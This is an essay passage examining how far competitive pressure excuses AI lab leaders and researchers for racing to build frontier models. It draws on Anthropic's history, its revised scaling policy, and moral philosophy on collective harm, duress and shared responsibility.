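Anthropic's history is a problem for both views. The agency view implies that more worried leaders would run a lab differently, yet Anthropic's founders were unusually worried and still ended up selling frontier models. The structural view leaves open why they entered a race they feared, since a chief executive can lose his job under competitive pressure, but there is no such penalty for declining to start a company.

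### The case for a careful lab

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' rationale, which is mostly about research. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers couldn't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models.

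Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. It didn't want safety research to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it thought a lab far behind the frontier would make much slower progress on safety. It also listed competitive races among the dangers of rapid progress.

Andy Matuschak, who researches software tools, found the document unpersuasive because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He expected the founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and wanted to know why they would resist it. He also found no explanation of how Anthropic would affect other labs.

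Anthropic's answer to the question about other labs is the "race to the top", which Anthropic (2026) defines as competition that gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. If a leading lab blocks requests for help with biological weapons and keeps its customers, its rivals can no longer claim that such a filter would ruin them, and lawmakers can ask why they don't have one. A lab with weak models can't put the same pressure on leading labs, because its experience doesn't show whether a leading lab could use the filter and keep its customers.

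### Ellen's charge

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the training program AI Safety Camp, argued in detail against Anthropic in a 2025 essay. He called its founders "moderate accelerationists", people who sped up AI while worrying about it. He warned readers that the essay was a countercase, not a balanced analysis. Much of the history in it comes from Karen Hao's book.

The charge starts with Amodei's work at OpenAI, where he co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, so that his safety researchers could train it with human feedback. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot.

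Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually. According to Hao, Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. He expected the lead to give his team time to make the model safe before a less careful competitor caught up. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

Scaling also brought in money for more scaling. Hao writes that Bill Gates was the last important skeptic at Microsoft as it considered its first investment in OpenAI. In April 2019 researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the $1 billion deal to go through.

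Ellen then points to the 2020 scaling laws paper, which four future founders of Anthropic, including Amodei, co-wrote and which gave competitors a reason to build bigger models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in another paper that year and began selling access to it in June. Ellen says Amodei hadn't intended such a quick commercial release. According to Hao, GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. The plan to use a lead for safety work therefore required OpenAI to keep the method quiet and the model off the market, which it didn't do.

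Anthropic has written that members of its founding team developed the scaling laws and that the team led the effort to train GPT-3.

Ellen's argument ends with the claim that the same people helped start the race and then founded another company to compete in it. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles. He gives no calculation for the estimate of a few years, which covers everything OpenAI did.

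### Whether scaling was coming anyway

According to Ellen, Amodei's team believed that another company would soon have scaled up language models if they hadn't. Hao's evidence that Google and others held back until ChatGPT came out counts against this, but it concerns OpenAI as a whole. It is harder to show that Amodei himself made the difference, because other leaders at OpenAI supported him. Hao reports that Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take "the biggest swing possible". They might well have built a very large model without Amodei. Still, some of his colleagues were proposing a slower approach, so his insistence could have made GPT-3 arrive sooner or made it larger.

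One participant in the discussion of Ellen's essay defended risk-aware people at the labs but conceded that GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI and had no direct safety benefit. He thought the acceleration was good because it made progress more gradual and left more time to study the systems. Chips improve every year, so if labs had put off building large language models, they could later have scaled them up much more suddenly, a situation researchers call a hardware overhang.

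Ellen replied that the boom had also led Nvidia to improve its chips and make more of them. If demand for AI creates new hardware, starting early doesn't just use up hardware that would have accumulated anyway. The other man agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips, but he still expected an early start to make progress more gradual. Ellen admitted that he didn't know how to model the effect, and nobody in the discussion offered numbers that could settle the question.

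They also disagreed about who should lead the labs. The defender argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on frontier models, people who worry less will do the work, and progress will slow only a little. Ellen asked what difference the worried people had made so far. They eventually agreed that the answer depended on whether the practical safety work at frontier labs can succeed. Having careful people in charge may be worth losing a few months if that work can succeed, but if it can't, a careful lab only makes the danger arrive sooner.

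An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 said that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao wasn't a reliable source on the company. The employee cited private information but had no time for a detailed rebuttal, so outsiders can't tell which claims are in doubt. An early investor added that Anthropic's founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere.

### A new company holds back

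In Hao's account, the people who left acted from both principle and ambition. They thought that Altman had misled them about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, and they wanted more control over how AI was developed. They also had a reason to hurry, because their own research on scaling laws implied that the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising and that a new company had to start soon or not at all. "We're on a clock, you know?" one of them told Hao. They faced this pressure only because they had already decided to build frontier models.

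Anthropic did at first behave differently from OpenAI. It kept the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022 and began offering it to customers only in early 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Its decision to keep a chatbot off the market for months before ChatGPT set off the boom is good evidence that a lab's leaders can choose restraint. But they couldn't have known how much money they were giving up, since even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be a hit.

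Anthropic may have sped up the race even while it held Claude back. Rumors about the chatbot reached OpenAI and may have influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release.

### The dispute over what Anthropic promised

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It didn't promise never to release the best model on the market, although many people remember the statement as broader than it was.

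Several people say they heard something stronger in private. The writer Gwern Branwen said he came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best model, then wait for someone else to release a better one before catching up. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had the same impression. According to a later critic of the company, some Anthropic employees said this had been a rough priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

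No recording or signed document has settled what Amodei said. He may have described a current plan that his listeners took for a promise, or he may have made a promise and changed his mind. He probably said something reassuring, since more than one person has a similar recollection, but their recollections can't establish that he committed the company to it.

In April 2023, a month after Anthropic published its core views, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI at the time. Anthropic estimated that this would cost a billion dollars over eighteen months. The plan was compatible with safety research on frontier models but is hard to reconcile with staying a step behind.

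### Claude 3 and the coding products

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said that its largest version, Opus, outperformed other companies' models on most common tests. People who remembered the private assurances thought the company had broken them. One defender answered that a slight advantage on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, was advertising and did not speed up the race much. A critic replied that rivals respond to an apparent lead as well as a real one, and that early users did find the model better. Neither gave evidence that a rival had changed its plans because of Claude 3.

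Claude then became popular with programmers, and by 2025 Anthropic's largest customer was Cursor, which makes AI coding software. In October 2024, Anthropic also released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by itself. Ellen calls Anthropic less reckless than OpenAI in its releases, but he thinks safety researchers ten years earlier would have warned against rushing to build agents and letting them write code alone.

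Coding tools differ from other products because AI researchers use them too. In 2023 Anthropic warned that AI systems that help with AI research could make progress "especially swift", and gave code models as an early example. It has since sold such tools. Those sales don't show how much Claude sped up AI progress, since rivals sold coding tools as well.

### The dropped pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy built on if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable of helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have specified safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

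Anthropic loosened some of the details in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. In May, when it was about to activate its security for the third level, it decided that this security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional pledge to pause. It attributes the change to a collective-action problem, in which a careful developer that paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

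Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they made a weak case for asking other companies to act. It added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to meet the stricter requirements by itself. To illustrate this last point, it cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which found that the highest level of security against theft by foreign governments was not currently possible.

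These reasons amount to a structural explanation, and Anthropic's leaders probably believe it. But the company abandoned the pledge because it expected careless rivals to overtake it if it paused, and it acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The episode is therefore much stronger evidence of what lab leaders believe about competition than of what competition would have done to them.

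Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or no longer believes its lead is significant. The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race behaves similarly. If all its leading rivals can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race against even one careless rival.

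Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a dropped pledge. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it a "strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Critics who had relied on the pledge accused Anthropic of breaking a promise.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. In the discussion of his post, one critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times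 that the policy did bind them. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change a commitment whenever its leaders think pausing is a bad idea.

Another critic accepted that incentives had forced Anthropic to act as it did, but thought the company should then be saying so loudly in public. Karnofsky had said that political will for slowing AI was much weaker than he had hoped. The critic answered that political will depends partly on what the heads of frontier labs tell the public. Amodei called for a slower pace seven months later.

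### What rivals copied

Anthropic claims some success for the race to the top. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and that some companies later added filters for questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also says its scaling policy made it develop stronger safeguards.

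These frameworks and laws are well documented, but Anthropic's influence on them is harder to establish. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their scaling policies, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. However, Anthropic had lobbied for such policies and already published one. It is also unclear how much the documents reduce risk. Ellen and others consider them weaker than the risk management that engineers use in other industries.

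Anthropic has not always wanted the law to go further than its own policy. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to change SB 1047, a safety bill that would have let the state sue developers over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic preferred to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe. Legislators amended the bill, Amodei then wrote to the governor with qualified support, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic gave reasons that sounded sincere, including that safety science was immature, but it was helping to weaken a rule that would have applied to its rivals too.

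Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's founding sped up the race, so any figure in months would be a guess. The best-supported part of Ellen's charge is about the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, where they published the scaling laws and trained the model that alerted other labs. Had they stayed, they would presumably have kept improving GPT. By leaving, they mainly added a competitor, and money that investors might not have given to OpenAI, rather than more researchers. It is reasonable to think that another strong competitor made everyone move faster, especially once Claude began to win customers.

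The benefits are just as uncertain, and some are easier to undo. Anthropic's board can approve a weaker safety policy, as it did in February 2026, while other labs will still know the scaling laws. The new legislation is harder to undo because a company can't repeal it, but it mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

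## When competitive pressure excuses a person and when it does not

Anthropic defended dropping its pledge to pause by predicting that careless rivals would otherwise set the pace. If that prediction is right, an executive could argue that his racing makes no difference, that a rival in his place would do worse, or that he never had a real choice. Philosophers have tested each defense on simpler cases, mostly about weapons, pollution and food.

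### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

A scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that the world would be better without such research, but says that somebody else would take the job if he turned it down. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in a 1975 essay, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Glover pointed out that if the excuse works for the scientist, it works for almost anyone, since there is always another applicant to be a hired killer or police torturer.

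According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on the essay, Glover still accepted that an act that truly changes nothing isn't wrong. But he thought people were often mistaken in believing that their acts changed nothing.

One mistake is to count a small harm as no harm. In an example from Glover, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of beans. They feel guilty, so when they come back a week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". But the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the damage, which is one lunch.

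Other harms arrive all at once, when enough people have acted to cross a threshold. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. After every twenty-fifth sale he orders another crate, and 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. A shopper who buys one chicken will probably change nothing. But she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so on average her purchase causes as much suffering as if the butcher had ordered one chicken just for her.

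The excuse is more convincing when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that each of two people's acts was enough to cause it. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

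Julia Nefsky doubts both answers. In a reply to Kagan, she argued that some harms build up so gradually that no single act triggers anything. In her example, adapted from Parfit, a thousand people each turn the dial of a torture machine up one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but he ends up in agony. Richard Chappell defended Kagan's side in the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), arguing that either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few of them trigger a large one. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky also asks Parfit why someone whose act changes nothing should count as a member of the group that does the harm, since a torturer could reply that the others hurt the victim and he only turned a dial.

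### Drivers and chief executives

Most of the recent debate is about people with very little influence. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveyed a range of moral principles and found none that obliges an individual to cut his greenhouse gas emissions. His test case is a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun. He doesn't think the drive is wrong, though he allows that the driver might do better to stay at home and that people who regularly waste gas should perhaps feel ashamed.

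Even if this argument excuses the driver, the head of a frontier lab can't easily use it. The driver is one of hundreds of millions, while the executive is one of a handful. If the danger depends on how many labs race, or on how fast the leaders go, one lab is much more likely than one car to push it past a threshold. One lab's actions can also spur another, as when Google's managers declared an emergency after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas people don't drive further because they see another SUV on the road.

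Glover calls an effect of this kind a spiral. When people start selling a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too, so a sale that seems trivial can lead to many more. Restraint could spread in the same way. Glover says that few people would notice if an unknown scientist turned down weapons work, but that it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell did. Altman and Amodei are closer to Russell in this respect.

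AI executives are more like the two shooters than the driver. Suppose two labs are each about to release a system that would cause the same disaster. Each lab's head can say that holding back would save nobody, but only if he is sure the other will go ahead. If he is 90% sure, he still has one chance in ten of preventing the disaster by holding back. Parfit thought a nuclear engineer could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person but not the same chance of killing a million people, and one in ten is a far bigger chance.

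The excuse would be much better if the executive really were certain that the others would race no matter what. Chappell argues in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that when everyone else is determined to do harm regardless, there is no point in holding back alone, and they are at fault. But if the race is an assurance game, Altman's racing doesn't prove that he would race no matter what, since he may be racing only because he expects Amodei to.

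### The careful lab's arithmetic

People who use the replacement argument to defend a careful lab usually claim that the lab does good, not just that it does no extra harm, because it may take the place of a more dangerous lab. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic built powerful AI and 30% if another company did. On those figures, joining the race appears to halve the risk.

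However, another commenter replied that Anthropic also has to get there first. Suppose it has a 25% chance of doing so, and that its presence makes the other labs hurry, adding d percentage points to the risk if one of them wins. Without the careful lab, the risk is 30%. With it, the risk is

0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × (30 + d) = 26.25 + 0.75d.

The careful lab therefore lowers the total risk only if 0.25 × 15, the reduction when it wins, is greater than 0.75 × d, the increase when it loses. This requires d to be below 5 percentage points.

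| Points added to the rivals' risk (d) | Total risk without the careful lab | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 26.25% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.75% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 30% | 32.25% |

Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The commenter offered 15% and 30% as beliefs someone might hold, and the 25% and the values of d are invented to illustrate the calculation.

The limit on d also rises with the careful lab's chance of winning. If that chance is p and the gap between the two risks is 15 points, d must stay below 15p/(1 − p). A lab with an even chance of winning can add almost 15 points to its rivals' risk and still do good overall, but a lab with a 10% chance can add less than 1.7. A company that joins the race and stays well behind the leaders is therefore the hardest to justify by this argument, unless it helps in some other way.

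Other assumptions make the calculation worse for the careful lab. If competition forces it to hurry too, and its own risk also rises by d, the limit drops from 5 points to 3.75. Coming first also may not stop anyone else. Suppose the careful lab has only one rival, which later builds its own system anyway, with a 30% risk. The careful lab has then added a second dangerous system instead of replacing the first, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 15% plus 30% of the remaining 85%, or 40.5%.

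Defenders answer that the first powerful AI could influence how people use and regulate later ones, and might help protect against them. If Anthropic's "race to the top" makes its rivals careful enough, d could even be negative. But an executive who relies on these benefits has to show that they outweigh the added haste.

The calculation also compares entering the race only with doing nothing. Glover's scientist could have done useful research elsewhere, or campaigned against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Someone with the money and talent to found a frontier lab could instead have spent those years working on safety without trying to build the most capable model, or pressing governments to restrain every lab.

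### Williams and the chemist who refuses

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams questioned whether a calculation like this could settle what a person should do. His example is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on them. The colleague tells him that the work will go on whatever he decides, and that if he refuses, the job will probably go to a man who would do it with more enthusiasm.

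The colleague is making the replacement argument, and if only results matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that people have a responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for the actions of others. George has built his life partly around convictions such as his opposition to these weapons. Williams argued that requiring him to set them aside whenever another person's plans change which choice has the best results is an attack on his integrity. He used "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and his deepest commitments.

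Williams didn't think integrity always came first. He also described Jim, a visitor to a South American village where a captain is about to have twenty people shot. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, but denied that the answer was as obvious as utilitarians make it. Jim knows more about his situation than a lab founder does, because he can see the captain, the guns and the prisoners, while the founder is guessing what rivals will do years from now and how they would behave if he weren't there.

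The objection from integrity is strongest against an executive who believes nobody should build powerful AI. It has less force against Amodei, who thinks the technology could do enormous good and wants people to build it carefully. Running a frontier lab doesn't obviously betray his convictions, so critics need a different argument to show he is wrong to run one.

One critic in the same online discussion proposed a rule that nobody should compete to build a machine likely to kill everyone, whatever others are doing. He compared the replacement argument to an assassin's offer to spare one of two victims if you kill the other yourself, which would still be murder. His opponent answered that the ban on murder works because nearly everyone accepts it, whereas the other labs would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The critic replied that principled people often have to follow a rule before the rest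 of society accepts it. Neither convinced the other, because the critic judged the rule by what it would achieve if everybody followed it, while his opponent judged it by what it would achieve now.

### Justification, excuse and duress

In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between justifying an act and excusing it. A firefighter who breaks down a door to reach a child has a justification. She accepts responsibility for the damage but denies that she did anything wrong. A sleepwalker who breaks down the same door has an excuse. He admits that it was a bad thing to do but denies that he is fully responsible.

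The careful lab's arithmetic is an attempt to justify racing, while "the race left me no choice" is an excuse. Executives who use both for the same decision risk contradicting themselves, because a justification claims the decision was right, and pleading pressure implies it would have been wrong if made freely. They can still use the two for different decisions. An executive might justify founding a lab by arguing that it would be safer than its rivals, and then plead pressure for releasing a model before its tests were finished.

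Duress can excuse people who act under a serious threat. A bank clerk who opens the vault with a gun at her head has helped the robbers, but hardly anyone would blame her. English and American criminal courts generally require a threat of death or serious injury that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted, and that the defendant had no safe way to escape. A threat to the defendant's income or property doesn't normally qualify, and English courts don't accept duress as a defense to murder.

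Losing a livelihood can reduce moral blame, even if it is no defence in criminal law. Many people would be lenient with Glover's scientist if he had a large family to feed and no hope of another job. But the head of a frontier lab who slows down and fails might lose his post, much of his influence and part of a fortune without facing poverty. He can also resign and still live very comfortably, an option the clerk doesn't have.

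Whether pressure excuses someone also depends on how the threat they face compares with the harm they might cause. We might forgive a shopkeeper for selling stale bread to avoid bankruptcy, but we wouldn't forgive him for selling bread he thought had a one in ten chance of poisoning the town. Executives who say that AI could kill everyone are describing about the largest harm possible, so the more seriously they take their own warnings, the less the threat of losing market share can excuse them.

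An executive may answer that he would bear the loss himself but can't impose it on thousands of employees and investors. This is a better argument, since an executive does owe them something. But the risk also falls on outsiders who, unlike the employees and investors, didn't choose to take part. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also can't claim that the law obliges them to put profit first, because both businesses are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a wider public purpose.

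The fear that a reckless rival will cause a catastrophe is serious enough to excuse racing, but nobody is using it to force the executive to race. He is deciding that racing would be the lesser evil, which is a justification that lawyers call necessity. He therefore needs the careful lab's calculation to show that racing is the lesser evil.

### People who built their own trap

Even a real threat may not excuse someone who voluntarily exposed himself to it. In *R v Sharp* (1987), a man who had joined a gang of armed robbers said that he had tried to pull out of a robbery and that the leader had threatened to blow his head off. An English appeal court held that a person can't plead duress if he willingly joins a gang that he knows might put him under that kind of pressure.

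The same reasoning applies outside the courts. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been unable to brake in time, but people still blame him because he had control earlier, when he decided to drive.

An executive's excuse therefore depends on what he did earlier and what he could have foreseen. Altman knew he was entering a competition when he proposed a lab in 2015 that would get to powerful AI before Google, so he can't now treat competition between labs as a misfortune that happened to him. He has a better excuse for the boom that followed ChatGPT, since almost nobody at OpenAI expected the product to be so popular. Anthropic's founders can less easily claim surprise, because they had already worked at a lab under competitive pressure before they started their own.

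A chief executive hired from outside the industry in 2027 would have a stronger excuse than a founder. She would face the same investors and rivals but would have had no part in creating the race. Her excuse would be weakened, though not removed, by the fact that she chose the job knowing what it involved. If OpenAI's founders and their successor all released an unsafe model under the same pressure, we could reasonably blame the founders more because of what they did before the pressure began.

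Parfit suggests a limit to this kind of blame. In one of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer, because the man would not have died if X had acted differently. A newcomer who makes the best of a race that others started may be like Y, but a founder who helped start the race can't claim the same excuse.

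### Many hands

Many people besides the executive contribute to a model's release. Researchers train the model, a safety team tests it, product managers set the date, and the board may have to approve the release. If it leads to disaster, each can blame the others. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials.

Thompson preferred to ask about each official separately whether his act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether he acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that may punish someone who could not have known what was going on and let everyone below him escape. He also rejected blaming the whole organization, because then nobody in particular has to answer for anything. He didn't think an official could clear himself just by showing that somebody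 else would have done the same.

Christopher Kutz goes further in his book *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people who intentionally do their part in a joint project are accountable for its results, even if their own part made no difference. Nefsky illustrates this with a picnic. While you fetch the drinks from the car, your friend ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. You did nothing wrong, but you still owe the gardener an apology or some help, because the picnic was your project too.

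A chief executive is clearly accountable in this sense for what his own lab does, but less clearly for the whole race. Kutz's theory requires a project that people intend to carry out together. Drivers who pollute the same air have no such project, and neither do rival labs, since each is trying to beat the others. Kutz also separates accountability from fault, so his theory can explain why an executive owes the public something without showing that he should have acted differently.

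Sometimes an organization does something that most of its leaders would reject if they thought about it as a whole. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), show how voting can lead to this. Suppose a lab's three directors agree to delay a model only if it is dangerous and a delay would make it safer.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | Delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
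| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The board is inconsistent even though each director is consistent. Most directors think the model is dangerous and most think a delay would help, yet the board votes to release it. Directors 2 and 3 can each defend their votes honestly, so blaming them individually may leave part of the failure unexplained. List and Pettit conclude that a company can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

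Even when an organization is itself to blame, List and Pettit allow that individuals can also be to blame for how they designed it, what they did as members of it, or what they carried out in its name. The head of a lab may have done all three. If he set up a release process in which nobody had to consider the danger and the delay together, he is partly responsible for what the process produces.

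### What a chief executive owes under Young's model

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that ordinary shoppers have responsibilities towards workers in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt breaks no law and means no harm, but she takes part in a system that harms those workers. Under Young's social connection model, people who help sustain an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it, which they can do only by working with others. This responsibility concerns what they should do next, and Young kept the ordinary idea of blame for people who commit a recognizable wrong.

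Young gave four parameters for working out how much a particular person should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Power is a person's influence over the process. The head of a frontier lab decides what the company trains and when it sells the result, and can get a meeting with a president or a senator. The head of OpenAI can't set Google's pace, but very few people could do more to change the race.

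Privilege is what a person gains from the existing structure. People who benefit from it can usually change their habits without serious hardship. Lab executives have gained wealth, fame and political influence from the AI boom, so they can give up far more without serious hardship than an ordinary customer or a junior employee can.

Interest is a person's stake in keeping the structure or changing it. Young thought the victims of an injustice had a special part to play in ending it because they had the most to gain. A chief executive's interests conflict, because the race makes him richer but a catastrophe would kill him along with everyone else. If he believes his own warnings, he should have a very strong interest in ending the race.

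Collective ability is the power to act through groups that already exist. Campaigners may need years to build an organization, but the heads of the leading labs already know one another, and their companies have a joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours. Competition law may limit what they can agree in private, but it doesn't stop them from asking a government to set the rule.

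Few people have as much power, privilege and collective ability as the chief executives of AI companies. So even if they are no more to blame for the race than anyone else who could have held their jobs, they have more responsibility than almost anyone else to do something about it.

Young was reluctant to blame people who fail to do their share. She thought others could criticize them for doing too little, but she reserved blame for wrongs already done. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that a person who has a responsibility to act and lets the time for acting pass is then guilty of not having acted. Her objection matters for AI because the chance to slow a race may not last. An executive who spends five years intending to support a treaty can't make up for it once the dangerous system exists.

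The philosopher Robin Zheng gives a more practical account of where such a person should start. In a 2018 article, she argues that social structures exist through people's roles, such as parent, teacher or employer, and through the expectations others enforce on people in those roles. Anyone in a role has some freedom to interpret it. If enough people push at the limits of what others expect of them, the structure begins to change.

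For a chief executive, this might mean telling investors in advance that the company will sometimes delay a product, so that a delay doesn't look like a failure. He could reward managers for finding dangers as well as for shipping models, or tell the company's lobbyists to support outside audits. A weakness of Zheng's view is that a board can dismiss an executive who pushes too far. But he can act well before that point, and directors and investors could also interpret their own roles differently.

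### Racing and failing to help end the race

These arguments suggest that competitive pressure may partly excuse executives for racing, but doesn't excuse them in the same way for failing to help end the race.

Competitive pressure is a better excuse for not slowing down alone than for not supporting a rule that would slow everyone down. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't, but under a shared rule it would have to slow down only when its rivals did. An executive who says "I would stop if the others stopped" has explained why he hasn't stopped, but not why he isn't trying to get the others to stop. If he means what he says, he has good reason to try.

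Sinnott-Armstrong similarly thinks it is better for his Sunday driver to enjoy the drive while working for a law against such drives than to stay at home and do nothing about the law. Parfit argues more generally that a person may have done the best he could, given what everyone else was doing, and still not have done what he ought. He should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether he could have persuaded its members to do so.

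Parfit also describes how such a group might begin, with each member promising to cooperate if all the others promise the same. Nobody risks cooperating alone, because the agreement takes effect only when everyone has joined. A conditional pause works in much the same way. A lab promises to stop developing more capable models if the other leading labs credibly stop too. The members have to be trustworthy, as Parfit says, and in AI they would also need some way to check that nobody was training a model in secret. These requirements make a conditional pause hard to carry out, but a lab can still easily propose one, and it loses very little if its rivals refuse.

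An executive who helps to end the race takes some risk. If he tells the public that his industry could cause a catastrophe, he may frighten investors, and if he asks for strict rules, he may anger a government that wants to win. If he has good reason to fear such a reaction, it may partly excuse him for speaking cautiously. But Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, so the risk can't always be too great to take.

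This position needs a stricter test than public statements, because otherwise an executive could race for ten years and satisfy it with an occasional essay. His statements do little to excuse him if his company's lobbyists are working against the rules he says he wants. Opposing a particular bill doesn't prove bad faith, since a bill can be badly written, but he should then be able to name a binding rule he would accept and show what he has done to get it passed. He also remains responsible for any racing that the pressure doesn't explain, such as releasing a model early when his lab already has a comfortable lead.

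Competition can hurt a lab that stops alone, but it doesn't require anyone to oppose an outside audit that would apply to every lab, or to tell the public that an agreement is impossible before proposing one. An executive who does these things helps maintain the pressure he cites as an excuse.

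## The responsibility of researchers and engineers at the labs

The head of a lab can decide to train a more capable model, but he needs researchers and engineers to build it. They have much less say over how fast the company moves. However, most of them could find a well-paid job elsewhere, and they know more than almost anyone about what they are building.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

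Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they needed to build such AI first because no rival would act as responsibly.

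Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make the company skip steps later. He also put some of the blame on people there, who he thought sometimes had an excessive fear of OpenAI and China that helped them justify pressing ahead.

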